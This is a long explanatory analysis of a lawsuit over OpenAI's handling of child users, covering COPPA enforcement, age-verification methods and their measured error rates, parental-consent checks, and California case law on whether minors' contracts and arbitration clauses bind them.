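Two cases about TikTok involve what children write about themselves. Musical.ly, TikTok's predecessor, paid $5.7 million in 2019. The FTC alleged that many users gave their age or school year in their profiles and that thousands of parents had complained. In a 2024 lawsuit, the Justice Department alleged that TikTok searched profiles for words suggesting a user was a child and sent matches to human reviewers, but applied such narrow criteria that many accounts stayed open. These allegations combine automated detection with complaints or human review, so they don't settle the legal effect of detection by software alone.

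Yelp, WW and Musical.ly all settled, so their cases show only what the government was prepared to allege. A court might read the statute more narrowly. Still, a company that wants to avoid a test case has good reason to treat a clear, repeated statement of age as if it counts.

### The FTC's inquiry into chatbots

On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered OpenAI, Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. Among other things, the agency asked how the companies enforce their age limits, handle personal information from conversations, and comply with COPPA.

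The orders are part of a study and contain no accusation that anyone broke the law. But OpenAI's answers could include the facts missing from its public pages, such as whether it searches chats for stated ages and how many under-13 accounts it closes. Investigators could also use the answers in a later enforcement case.

In January 2025, the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department over alleged harm to young users. The agency did not publish the complaint, so the referral gives little guidance on what a chatbot company knows about a user's age.

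### Why *Doe* doesn't rely on COPPA

Private individuals can't sue under COPPA. Congress left enforcement mainly to the FTC and state attorneys general, so the mother could not bring a COPPA claim even if OpenAI plainly knew her daughter's age. States have to bring COPPA claims in federal court, but the eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October filed in their own courts.

A family can sometimes get around the restriction. In *Jones v. Google*, the federal appeals court covering California and Hawaii held that COPPA does not block state-law claims about the same conduct. The *Doe* plaintiffs could therefore have tried a state privacy claim for MC1 based on COPPA's standards.

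Such a claim would have left out MC2 and the many class members who were 13 to 17 when they signed up. It would also have raised the question of what OpenAI knew about each child, which could differ between accounts and make a class action harder. The plaintiffs' contract theory avoids both problems.

### Why a stated age is hard to act on

People type "I'm 12" for many reasons. An adult may be joking about her sense of humour, and a novelist may want dialogue for a child character. A father may paste in his daughter's message and ask how to answer it. Parents also hand their phones to their children, so a 12-year-old may be typing from a 40-year-old's account.

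The last case is awkward for OpenAI because the account's age category would be correct and the child would still be giving the company her data. Moving the mother's account to the teen version would restrict the mother and do little about the child's data. It would be better for ChatGPT to detect when a child is using it and respond accordingly.

Small error rates also matter because ChatGPT has so many users. Suppose one user in 10,000 (an invented figure) types something in a given week that wrongly suggests they are under 13. With a billion weekly users, that would be 100,000 accounts. If OpenAI locked them all immediately, many adults would lose access to their work because of a joke or a short story.

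But these difficulties are a reason to check the statement before acting on it, not to ignore it. Zhang and colleagues' experiment showed that software can often detect whether a remark is about the speaker. MC1 allegedly gave her age twice, alongside questions about homework and her mother, which is much better evidence of her age than a single line in a story.

### Possible responses

OpenAI could respond in several ways when a user credibly says she is a child. These responses differ in how much they protect real children and how much trouble they cause adults mistaken for children.

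| Response | If the user is 12 | If the user is an adult | Effect on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a birth date again | She may correct it, or lie again | A few seconds lost | None if she gives an older age |
| Apply the teen version | She gets safeguards but stays | Some features lost until age is shown | Collection continues |
| Pause training and memory | Her new chats stay out of training | Less personalised replies | Less use, but collection continues |
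| Suspend until age is shown | She loses access | A selfie or document needed | Collection through chats stops |

Asking her age again is the easiest option, but it works only if the question doesn't reveal which answer will let her continue. A child who reads "You must be 13 to continue. How old are you?" learns what to type. Asking only for a date of birth is better, especially if OpenAI doesn't automatically accept an answer that contradicts the age she just gave.

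Teen protections are easy to reverse and would give a child some help immediately. But on their own, they would leave a 12-year-old on a service that OpenAI says is not meant for her. Applying them because she said she was 12 would also weaken OpenAI's argument about actual knowledge.

Suspension fits the minimum-age rule best. Anthropic takes a version of this approach with its chatbot Claude, which it doesn't allow people under 18 to use. According to a news report on thevergetoday.pages.dev, Anthropic flags users who say they are minors during chats and is introducing measures to detect and disable under-age accounts. OpenAI's task is harder because it admits 13-year-olds and must distinguish them from children a few months younger.

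Suspending an account also means asking a user who may be a child for more personal data, either a selfie or a document. The FTC reduced the legal risk of collecting this data in February 2026, when it said it would not bring COPPA cases against general-audience services that collect data solely to determine a user's age, if they meet conditions such as deleting the data promptly.

An immediate lockout could also do harm. A child who has just described hurting herself should get a crisis number before she loses access to the chat. And if children learn that giving their real age closes the account, they will stop giving it, and ChatGPT will respond to them as if they were adults.

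The best approach is probably to combine these responses in order. After one credible statement, OpenAI could pause training and memory and apply the teen protections while it asks a neutral question about age. If the user confirms that she is under 13, or further evidence continues to suggest it, OpenAI could suspend the account, set a deadline for showing an older age, and delete the data if nobody does. An adult who had been joking would lose little at the first stage. A 12-year-old could still get past the question by lying, but OpenAI would no longer use her age to improve its answer while ignoring it in how it treats her account.

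## What would it take to check a child's age or a parent's consent?

OpenAI's rules require a user to be at least 13 and, if she is under 18, to have a parent's permission, but her own word can't establish either. Companies already check ages with identity documents, software that estimates age from a face, and, increasingly, a signal from the user's phone. The federal rules on children under 13 list several accepted methods for verifying a parent's consent, and a company could choose to use them for a 16-year-old too.

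### Identity documents

To prove her age, a user photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card and usually takes a live selfie for comparison, as in ChatGPT's Persona check. The company running the check then compares her birth date with the current date, as the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C* describes. This creates a copy of the document, a picture of her face and a record of the result.

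Documents work as well at 13 as at 18. If a girl turns 13 tomorrow, her passport shows that she is too young today.

A child can still use a forged document, or an older sister's if nobody compares the faces. The bigger problem for a service open to 13-year-olds is that many of them have no photo ID, because they are too young to drive and many American families have no passports. Requiring ID from everyone would keep 12-year-olds off ChatGPT, but it would also keep out many teenagers whom its terms allow.

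### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation needs only a selfie. A model trained on faces of known ages estimates the user's age from features such as skin texture and bone structure, without needing to identify the person. The service may receive the estimate itself or just a result such as whether the user is over 18.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that estimates age from photos on large collections of official photos. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) reported average errors ranging from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa, using good-quality photos of people aged 14 to 30. Hanaoka cautions that estimates can skew too high or too low and that developers still need to improve results on poorer photos, which would include many selfies taken in dim light.

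An error of two years matters most near an age limit, so services often require an estimate well above the legal age. NIST tests one version of this approach, called Challenge 25. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) defines the false positive rate as the share of 14- to 17-year-olds whom the software judges to be over 25. The lowest rate in NIST's May 2026 results was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

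That is a good result for keeping minors out of an adult service, but most adults aged 18 to 24 would need another way to prove their age.

A service can't use the same approach at 13 without turning away many of the teenagers it wants to admit. NIST also ranks software by its average error for ages 13 to 16, and the lead changes quickly. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reports that Yoti, a British company, was first in the summer of 2025. ROC (2026), an American competitor, announced in March 2026 that it ranked first. But the average error for that age group doesn't show how many 12-year-olds would get past a limit of 13.

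The table gives the combined results of seven providers in Australia's government-funded trial of age checks, with the age limit set at 13 (Age Check Certification Scheme, *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D*, 2025).

| True age | Tests | Passed as 13 or over | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 | 45% | 55% |
| 11 | 226 | 47% | 53% |
| 12 | 1,315 | 63% | 37% |
| 13 | 1,485 | 76% | 24% |
| 14 | 1,596 | 90% | 10% |
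| 15 | 453 | 94% | 6% |
| 16 | 923 | 99% | 1% |

The software passed 63% of 12-year-olds and 76% of 13-year-olds, so a pass is very weak evidence that a child is 13 rather than 12. It also refused nearly a quarter of the 13-year-olds, who were old enough.

The trial's report suggests that a service with a limit of 13 could admit only users whose estimated age is at least 16. That would work badly, judging by the report's own figures. In a separate test with the limit at 16, the software passed 25% of children under 13 and refused 62% of 13-year-olds. These results come from six providers, after the testers left out two that performed consistently badly.

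Elsewhere, the same report claims that systems with a limit of 13 "reliably" reject children of 11 and 12. The table contradicts this, so the measurements are more useful than the report's optimistic summary of them. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* (2025) similarly says that the evidence contradicted some of the trial's preliminary findings. The digital-rights group's chair, John Pane, had resigned from the trial's advisory board over his concerns.

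The trial's results near 18 are better, at least for services that can send uncertain cases to a second check. In the report's example, a service for adults accepts anyone estimated at 21 or older, refuses anyone estimated at under 15, and asks everyone in between for more evidence. False acceptances approach zero only at estimates of 21 or 22 and above. The trial also found more false acceptances among people with darker skin, and results varied with gender presentation and lighting.

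Persona took part in the trial, but the combined figures don't show how well its software performed. Some providers have probably improved since 2025, though they would need to improve enormously before ChatGPT could use a selfie to enforce its minimum age.

### Age signals from a phone

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) uses a method that needs neither a document nor a selfie. The governor signed the act in October 2025, and the legislature amended it in September 2026 through AB 1856 (text in CalMatters, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

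An adult account holder will enter the main user's age or birth date when setting up a phone or computer. For a child's phone, the account holder is a parent or guardian. The operating system converts the answer into one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When the user downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the bracket and may not ask for more information than the law requires.

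For ChatGPT, the phone signal's most important feature is that it would distinguish children under 13 from teenagers, as long as a parent had entered the child's age correctly. OpenAI's age prediction does not make that distinction.

The signal relies on the age a parent enters, which nobody checks, though a parent has less reason to lie than a child. A phone may have a father's birth date on it because he set it up for himself, then gave it to his son a year later. The signal also describes a device's main user, so a girl who borrows her mother's tablet will appear to be an adult. A child who opens ChatGPT only in a browser may avoid the signal, since lawmakers dropped a plan to extend the law to browsers and websites.

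The law treats a developer that receives a signal as knowing the user's age bracket. If the developer has its own "clear and convincing" information that the user is a different age, it must use that information instead. The statute's examples are of ages supplied through an account holder, but the list is not exhaustive. If a Californian child using an adult's phone told ChatGPT twice that she was 12, the state's attorney general could argue that OpenAI had to act on it.

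Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties run up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Operating-system companies have until July 2027 to offer a way to enter an age on devices set up before that year. The law covers minors in California, so a family in Hawaii would benefit only if Apple, Google and app developers extended the system beyond the state.

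### State laws that also require a parent's approval

California's law covers age but not parental consent. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) records that the Senate removed the bill's provisions on parental controls. A 16-year-old's phone will therefore send OpenAI a signal that he is 16 or 17, but the law doesn't require anyone to ask a parent whether he can use ChatGPT.

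Utah, Texas and Louisiana went further, requiring app stores to verify users' ages and block minors from downloading apps without a parent's approval, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*. If those laws work as written, a parent would have to approve the ChatGPT app before a minor could install it. That would come closer to what the *Doe* plaintiffs want than anything OpenAI does now, but approving a download is not the same as agreeing that a company may train AI on a child's conversations.

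Texas's age-check law was due to start on 1 January 2026 and Utah's on 6 May, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Age Verification Bill Advances to Governor Newsom* (2025). But a federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment, and the state appealed. These laws are open to challenge mainly because they cover every app, including news and Bible apps, and require every adult to prove their age. A law limited to chatbots would restrict less speech, but it could still be challenged.

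### Federal guidance on age checks

A company that asks an unknown user for a selfie to estimate their age may collect a photo of a nine-year-old without her parents' consent, which COPPA normally forbids. When the FTC amended its COPPA rule in April 2025, an industry group asked for an exception for photos used to estimate age, but the agency did not create one.

Ten months later, in its *COPPA* policy statement of February 2026, the FTC removed most of the risk in another way, by promising not to bring cases over such checks if companies meet several conditions. A company must use the information only for the check, delete it promptly, protect it, explain the practice in its privacy policy and get written assurances from any contractor. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the method is likely to be "reasonably accurate".

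A facial estimate might meet the accuracy condition at 18. It would be hard to defend at 13 on the Australian figures.

The statement encourages age checks but doesn't require them. It also says that a check identifying a user as 11 gives the company actual knowledge that she is a child, so the company can't ignore the result. Commissioners approved the statement 2–0, according to the FTC, and plan to review the COPPA rule. Until they finish that review or withdraw the statement, companies are relying on a promise about enforcement rather than a change in the law.

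### How a company can confirm a parent's consent

COPPA requires a method "reasonably calculated" to make sure that the person consenting is the child's parent. The current rule, in the eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, lists the following methods and lets companies propose others.

| Method | What it shows about the adult | How a child might get round it |
|---|---|---|
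| Signed form, returned by post, fax or scan | Someone signed as an adult | Forge the signature |
| Payment card or account | The person can use an account whose holder gets a notice of each transaction | Borrow a card and hope nobody reads the notice |
| Phone call to trained staff | The caller can pass as an adult | Ask an older friend to call |
| Video call with trained staff | The person looks and sounds like an adult | Ask an older friend to appear |
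| Identity document checked against a database | The document's details are genuine | Copy a parent's details |
| Questions about the adult's history | The person knows things a 12-year-old at home shouldn't | Get help from an older relative |
| Photo identity document matched to a live picture | The adult is the person on the document | Find another willing adult |
| Email or text, plus a follow-up | Someone controls that address or number | Give a second address of their own |

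None of these methods proves that the adult is this child's parent. Even the strictest method, matching a face to an identity document, shows only who the adult is. To prove the relationship, a company would need something like a birth certificate or a custody order, and the rule doesn't require either. A 19-year-old cousin could pass most of these checks, although trained staff can question a caller who sounds unsure, and a card notice gives the real parent a chance to object.

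The standard is still far stricter than what OpenAI does. It is harder for a boy to find a cooperative adult with a bank card than to click "Continue", and the adult may ask why he needs the card.

Email and text are the easiest ways for parents to give consent, but also the weakest. The rule allows them only for services that don't disclose children's personal information to others.

The amendments in the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) made it easier for companies to use payment cards to check a parent's consent. Companies previously had to tie the card check to a payment, and many charged a small amount and then refunded it. An organisation that certifies companies' COPPA compliance told the FTC that parents chose this option up to 11% of the time when they knew they would get the money back. The FTC dropped the requirement for a charge, expecting more parents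 to agree. The same organisation warned that children under 13 increasingly have their own debit cards, but gave no data.

Parents may also fail to respond for ordinary reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023), a research group, found that many parents don't know what verifiable parental consent is or why a company is asking for it. Children also tend to ask at bad moments, such as when a parent is driving or cooking dinner.

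### Consent to AI training

COPPA requires a parent's consent to be informed, so before a parent agrees, the company must explain what information it will collect, how it will use it and who else may receive it. If the company later makes a material change to those practices, it must ask for consent again.

COPPA's rules already let a parent agree to a company collecting and using a child's data but refuse to let the company share it with third parties. Under the 2025 amendments, the company must also get separate verifiable consent for that sharing, unless the service can't work without the sharing. The FTC stated that disclosing a child's data to train or develop AI is not "integral" to a service, so a company needs separate consent for it.

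Under the new rule, a reading app that sends a nine-year-old's stories to another company to train a chatbot needs separate consent from her parents. The rule doesn't clearly require OpenAI to offer training as a separate choice when it trains its own models on a 12-year-old's chats, because no third party is involved. OpenAI would still need parental consent once it knew the child's age, and would have to disclose the training. These requirements don't cover 16-year-olds.

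### A sign-up with both checks

This sign-up process is hypothetical, but each part uses a method that already exists or will exist from January 2027. The service has the same age rules as ChatGPT. It asks for a birth date without revealing the minimum age, then compares the answer with the phone's age signal. If the two conflict, it uses the lower age, and a user must show a document to continue if the signal puts them under 13. Anyone aged 13 to 17 then gives a parent's phone number or email address, and can't start chatting until the parent approves.

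Suppose a 12-year-old girl has a phone on which her mother entered the girl's real age. If the girl gives her true birth date, she can't get past the first screen. If she claims to be 15, her claim conflicts with the phone's age signal, and she can't get past the request for a document. Her mother sees nothing in either case, because the service has no reason to contact her.

Suppose the girl instead uses her mother's old tablet, which identifies its user as an adult. She claims to be 15, so the service asks for a parent's consent. Her mother receives a message that a child born in 2011 wants an account, and refuses because she knows her daughter was born in 2014. The consent step catches a false age that the age check missed.

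The girl could still get in by claiming to be 30 on the same tablet. Both sources would then indicate that she was an adult, and the service would never ask for a parent. It could catch more such children by asking everyone who signs up as an adult for a selfie, but that would burden millions of people to find a small group. The remaining safeguard would be to predict her age from her later conversations.

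A 16-year-old boy with his own phone would find the process simpler. His birth date matches the signal, so he doesn't need to show a document. He enters his mother's number, and she gets a text linking to a page that lists what the service collects, including chats, photos and voice recordings. On that page, she agrees to let him use the service but refuses to let the company train its models on his data, then confirms her choices with her bank card. His account opens a few minutes later.

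If the parent never answers, the child can't use the service, and the company deletes the parent's number after a set time. The child could also give the number of a 19-year-old friend, who could approve the account with his own card. The company would then have a record of consent from an adult who isn't the child's parent.

### Chatbots that ask for more

Google comes closer to this model for younger children. In May 2025, it told parents that children under 13 could soon use its Gemini chatbot through accounts that a parent creates and supervises in Family Link, its parental-control service. A parent therefore has to act before the child's first chat, whereas a parent and child using ChatGPT may link their accounts months later or never. Google also said it would not train its AI on these children's data. But a child can avoid Family Link by claiming to be an adult on an ordinary account,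 so Google still has to find out which users are children.

Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, took a stricter approach. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 and check ages with its own model and outside tools, including Persona. OpenAI uses similar tools, but an adult mistaken for a minor has a much stronger reason to complete the check on Character.AI, because she loses the main feature until she proves her age. ChatGPT would let her keep chatting in the teen version.

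### The objections to checking

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, opposes age checks altogether. EFF (2026) argues that every method makes people hand over sensitive information that links their identity to what they do online, and that companies can leak or misuse that information. The objection is serious for chatbots because people tell them about their health, marriages and legal troubles. Someone asking about an abusive husband, for example, has good reason not to want her identity linked to the conversation.

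A breach at Discord, a chat platform, exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* cites it as an example of the risk in having each website run its own checks.

Companies can reduce this risk by keeping less data. Two providers in the Australian trial, Yoti and Privately, could estimate age on the user's own device. Privately's software sends no image anywhere, so the company has no photo for thieves to steal, and it usually took less than five seconds, even on cheap phones. Most providers deleted face images once they had an estimate, and deletion within seconds leaves thieves very little time to steal them. But users can't easily confirm that a company has deleted an image, and estimating age on the device doesn't fix the errors at 13.

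Requiring documents also excludes adults without a driving licence or passport, who may be poor, elderly or recent immigrants. Facial estimation could help those who are clearly over 18, but it would help a 19-year-old much less. A fair system would need several methods, including some that don't involve a camera.

Phone signals are the best answer so far to the concern about anonymity, because an app learns only an age bracket and the adult shows no document. EFF still considers California's law unconstitutional. It accepts that the law doesn't require age verification, but expects the penalties to push operating-system companies and app stores to adopt it. That could happen, though AB 1856 gives companies less reason to ask for identity documents, because it protects them from liability for a wrong signal if they made a good-faith effort to comply.

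Consent checks create their own privacy problem, because the parent has to identify herself to a company whose services she may never use. A card check requires less personal information than a face match, and it is probably enough when the child is a 16-year-old who wants help with algebra.

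## Does a child's click count as a parent's consent in California?

A child's click almost certainly doesn't count as a parent's consent, because under a 2021 California law, a child can't supply that consent by claiming to have it. But California generally lets minors make contracts without a parent, so the *Doe* plaintiffs also have to show that OpenAI's terms are a kind of contract no minor can make. Federal judges rejected a very similar argument against Facebook in 2014 and 2015.

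### The plaintiffs' argument

As Bot Mutiny reports it, the argument has six steps:

1. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission.
2. Only the child clicks "Continue", and OpenAI never contacts the parent.
3. Under section 1568.5 of California's Civil Code, a minor's statement that a parent has consented is not consent. OpenAI therefore has no parent's consent.
4. Under section 6701 of the Family Code, minors can't delegate power or make contracts about certain personal property. The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT's terms fall under these prohibitions.
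5. A contract that section 6701 prohibits is void from the start, so the child doesn't have to cancel it.
6. The arbitration clause is part of that contract, so it never took effect either.

OpenAI's documentation largely supports the facts here. The dispute will be about the law, mainly whether section 6701 covers ChatGPT's terms. The plaintiffs say they are the first to ask California courts to apply these laws to an AI company, and they call the application "straightforward".

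### What section 1568.5 does

Section 1568.5 of the California Civil Code (2021) says that a minor's "representation" that a parent or guardian agreed does not count as consent "for purposes of this chapter", meaning the code's chapter on consent to contracts. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 891* (2021) added this one-sentence section. The governor approved the bill on 28 June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's launch.

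Lawmakers wrote AB 891 with online terms in mind. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 891 (Cunningham)* (2021), traces the problem to a Facebook advertising programme that showed children's "likes" to their friends. Facebook's terms had users under 18 "represent" that a parent also agreed. The bill's sponsor, the Children's Advocacy Institute, compared this to a school permission slip on which the child signs that her parents said it was OK. The Assembly passed the bill 74–0, and the committee knew of no opposition.

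Section 1568.5 probably covers free services. It contains no exception for them, the committee wrote about "various internet services" in general, and Facebook was free. A contract requires each side to give something, and permission to use a child's data can count as giving something even without any payment.

OpenAI's wording differs slightly from Facebook's. A child who accepts OpenAI's terms agrees to a rule that she must have parental permission, without expressly stating that she has it. OpenAI could argue that she has therefore made no "representation" about her parents. But that argument would hardly help OpenAI show that a parent consented, because it would not have even the child's word for it.

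It is harder to say what happens to a contract when the parent hasn't consented. Section 1568.5 doesn't require a parent's consent or make a contract void without it. For MC2, who was 16, the permission requirement comes from OpenAI's own terms. OpenAI could concede that his mother never agreed and still argue that he made a contract himself.

According to the committee's analysis, companies generally need a parent's consent to establish a "binding contract" with a minor, which helps the plaintiffs. But the defense can cite its explanation that minors can make most contracts as adults do and cancel them later. The two statements are consistent if "binding" means that the minor can't cancel the contract.

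### Void or voidable

The main rules are in the California Family Code's *Capacity To Contract* (2010 edition), and the Senate committee described the same rules in 2021. Under section 6700, a minor can generally make contracts just as an adult can, but also has a "power of disaffirmance". To disaffirm a contract is to cancel it on the ground that one was a minor. Section 6701 then lists three things a minor cannot do:

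- give a delegation of power;
- make a contract relating to real property, such as land or a house;
- make a contract about personal property that is outside the minor's "immediate possession or control".

Section 6710 of the California Family Code (*Disaffirmance Of Contracts*, 2010 edition) lets a minor cancel other contracts "before majority or within a reasonable time afterwards", unless another statute provides otherwise. A 16-year-old who orders a bicycle can therefore cancel the contract at 17, but it remains in force until he does.

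Whether a minor's contract is *void* or *voidable* affects nearly everything the plaintiffs want. Contracts covered by section 6701 are void, so they never had any effect, while other contracts by minors are voidable and stand until the minor cancels them.

| | If the terms are void | If they are voidable |
|---|---|---|
| Does the minor have to cancel? | No | Yes, before 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards |
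| Does continued use matter? | Probably not | Yes, it can show that the minor kept the contract |
| Arbitration clause | Never applied | Applies unless the minor validly cancels |
| Class members who are now 20 or 21 | Same position as the others | May have waited too long |
| Data OpenAI has already used | The terms never permitted the use | The permission may still cover past use |

A ruling that the terms are void would apply to every minor who clicked, which suits a class action. If the terms are only voidable, the court may have to examine what each class member did after signing up, since some will have cancelled and millions may still be using ChatGPT every day.

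The plaintiffs' two statutes also have different effects. If section 6701 makes the terms void, they are void even for a boy whose father approved of the account, because the section has no exception for parental consent. If section 6701 doesn't apply, section 1568.5 only prevents OpenAI from treating the boy's click as his father's agreement. Section 1568.5 therefore wouldn't void OpenAI's terms, even though it is the statute that best describes what OpenAI does at sign-up.

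### C.M.D. v. Facebook

The closest earlier case is about the Facebook advertising programme that led to section 1568.5. A group of minors sued Facebook for using their names and pictures alongside advertisements. They argued that section 6701 made their agreement to Facebook's terms void.

Judge Richard Seeborg, in the same federal district as *Doe*, dismissed the case in March 2014. According to Courthouse News, he compared Facebook's permission to use names and pictures to the "garden-variety rights" people grant in many contracts. He found that the minors had not made Facebook their agent. *Court Rules That Kids Can Be Bound By Facebook's Member Agreement* (2014), on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, explains that he also refused to apply the rule on personal property to a licence, so he found the terms voidable rather than void.

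The minors appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and Hawaii, and lost again in *C.M.D. v. Facebook, Inc.* (2015). The judges held that a delegation of power means appointing an agent to act on the minor's behalf and for their benefit, but Facebook had used the names and pictures for itself. They also held that the personal-property rule is meant to stop minors from "contracting away future rights", and that the minors' permission to Facebook didn't involve such rights.

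As a fallback, the minors argued that they had cancelled the contract by suing. The judges rejected this too, because under California law a person can't keep the useful part of a contract and reject the rest, and the minors had kept using Facebook after they sued.

OpenAI also gets permission to use what children provide, and when it trains a model on a girl's chats, it acts for itself, not as her agent. If a judge follows *C.M.D.*, the *Doe* plaintiffs' delegation argument will probably fail.

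The judge in *Doe* doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's decision, which the court marked as not precedent. The plaintiffs can also argue that their case is different because training can affect a child for longer than an advertisement does. Facebook can stop showing a boy's picture, but OpenAI may not be able to remove what a model learned from his chats.

They can point out that lawmakers passed section 1568.5 later, in response to Facebook's practice. That helps them less than it might seem, because the legislature left sections 6700 and 6701 unchanged and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning didn't depend on whether any parent had consented.

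### I.B. v. Facebook

The plaintiffs' best precedent is about children who spent their parents' money on Facebook. *Minors' Suit Over Facebook Credits Survives in Part* (Balasubramani, 2012) describes two of them. One had his mother's permission to buy $20 of credits for a game called Ninja Saga, then ran up a bill of several hundred dollars. The other took his parents' debit card and spent more than $1,000.

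In October 2012, the court ruled that the parents' money was not in the children's possession or control, so the claim that these purchases were void could proceed. It also held that the children could cancel the whole contract, rejecting Facebook's argument that they couldn't because they had already received the credits.

The part about void contracts is hard to apply to ChatGPT. A selfie on MC1's phone was in her possession when she uploaded it, and so was her own account of her feelings. A boy who uploads his mother's tax return for help with a money question would be closer to the children in *I.B.*, but the proposed class includes anyone who typed a single token.

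The case became a class action in March 2015, when Judge Beth Labson Freeman let a nationwide class, estimated in the hundreds of thousands, seek changes to how Facebook handled minors' purchases, according to Fortune (2015). She didn't let the class pursue refunds as a group, because the amounts would vary from case to case.

The *Doe* plaintiffs want money for a much larger class, so they may face the same objection. Under their formula, a court could at least calculate each child's share from the number of tokens the child contributed. OpenAI could reply that a thousand tokens of copied homework aren't worth the same as a thousand tokens about a girl's health.

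*I.B.* is also relevant because MC1 and MC2 live in Hawaii. The law firm Carlton Fields says that before ruling on the class, the court considered whether California's Family Code applied to minors outside the state. Freeman then allowed a nationwide class, which gives the Hawaii family some support if OpenAI argues that the Code doesn't protect them.

### Did the child agree to anything?

Under a third approach, a court doesn't need to decide whether a contract is void or voidable, because no contract exists unless both sides agreed to it. In *Doe v. Roblox Corporation* (2022), a judge in the same federal district considered the case of a girl who had signed up for the gaming platform Roblox at age 10. According to a notice above the "Sign Up" button, clicking it meant agreeing to the terms, including the arbitration clause.

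The judge held that Roblox had not shown that she agreed, because a child of that age would not have understood from an inconspicuous notice that she was accepting complicated legal terms. He also relied on the facts that Roblox knew her age from her birth date and did not require an adult's permission. He limited the ruling to that early stage of the case, before the parties had presented evidence.

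MC1 was 12, so the comparison with her is fairly close. But OpenAI would point to two differences. Its terms require permission, and if she entered a false birth date, it didn't know her age at sign-up. The plaintiffs could answer that a permission rule gives a 12-year-old little protection if nobody checks it, and that much depends on how clearly the "Continue" screen explained what she was accepting.

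This approach would work less well for MC2 and for the class. A 16-year-old can understand more than a 10-year-old, and OpenAI may have changed its sign-up screen since November 2022. A court might have to consider different ages and screens separately, whereas the section 6701 argument applies equally to every minor.

### Who would decide, a judge or an arbitrator?

If the terms are only voidable, OpenAI will probably ask the court to send the children's claims to arbitration. Courts have disagreed about what happens when a minor cancels a contract that contains an arbitration clause. Some contracts also have a *delegation clause*, which lets the arbitrator decide whether the arbitration agreement is valid.

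In *J.R. v. Electronic Arts* (2024), the California Court of Appeal upheld a judge's refusal to send a minor to arbitration. The boy had cancelled all his contracts with the games company, including the arbitration agreement and its delegation clause.

Federal judges have been less receptive. In December 2025, Judge Yvonne Rogers, in the same district as *Doe*, sent a girl's claims over the game Coin Master to arbitration in *Williams v. Moon Active*. The girl's lawyers had written to the company cancelling "all contracts". Maatman, Anderson and Bjork (2025), in *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration*, explain that Rogers treated this as a challenge to the whole contract, which the delegation clause left to the arbitrator. To get a decision from the judge, the girl would have had to challenge the delegation clause specifically. According to Courthouse News,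 Judge Huie reached a similar result for six children who played Fortnite, despite the *Electronic Arts* decision.

The *Doe* plaintiffs have an advantage because OpenAI's terms reserve disputes about enforceability for the courts of San Francisco. A judge will therefore probably decide whether MC1 and MC2 are bound, though the judge could still find that they are.

Other recent rulings depend on what the parents did. In *Garcia v. Roblox*, a California federal judge held in February 2026 that a girl had to arbitrate claims that Roblox secretly recorded her online interactions. The law firm Vedder explains that her parents had accepted the arbitration clause and she kept using the service in 2025, when it required users to agree again. One version of the sign-up screen used a "Continue" button.

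Three months later, in *A.A. v. Roku*, another judge sent six children's data claims to arbitration, although all six were under 13 and had never accepted any terms. Their parents had bought the streaming devices, created the accounts and accepted the terms, according to National Law Review's *Click, Agree, and Your Kids Are Bound* (2026). The judge found it fair to hold the children to their parents' agreement because the children had used those accounts.

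These two cases help OpenAI less than the results suggest, because a parent had agreed in both. The mother in *Doe* alleges that OpenAI never asked her, so OpenAI would have to rely on the children's own clicks.

The Ninth Circuit may provide clearer guidance in an appeal about Bloxflip, a website where children allegedly gambled with Roblox's currency. A judge refused to send the parents' claims to arbitration. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit declined to uphold that decision without full consideration, as Mealey's reported in *9th Circuit Denies Quick Win To Roblox Players' Parents On Arbitration Dispute* (2026). The site's developer argued in an April brief that the judge should have ordered arbitration, according to Mealey's. A published decision on whether the children are bound would carry more weight in *Doe* than *C.M.D.* does.

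Arbitration can leave a family with very little. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother said Character.AI had forced her into arbitration under a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15. She said the contract capped the company's liability at $100, and that the company refused to take part in the arbitration once she had filed it. OpenAI's terms also cap its liability at $100 for a child on a free account.

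### OpenAI's likely defences

The defences below are predictions, because the published coverage reports no answer from OpenAI in court and no motion or ruling on these questions. Some are based on Facebook's *Motion to Dismiss* (2012), which argued that the company's terms were neither void nor voidable.

OpenAI's strongest defence is probably that personal data isn't the kind of property section 6701 means. *C.M.D.* supports this, and much of what a child types is hard to describe as property outside her control. The plaintiffs could answer that she clicks "Continue" before her chats exist, so she gives away rights in things she doesn't yet possess. But the Facebook users in *C.M.D.* also agreed to the terms before they "liked" anything, and they still lost.

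**The children kept the benefit.** MC1 got dinner ideas and homework help, and MC2 got help with schoolwork. Under *C.M.D.*, a minor who keeps using a service can't claim to have cancelled the contract. *I.B.* suggests that a minor who has already benefited can still cancel if they give up the whole contract. Whether the two children stopped using ChatGPT therefore matters, but the press accounts don't report it. This defence is irrelevant if the terms were void from the start, because the children would have had no contract to cancel.

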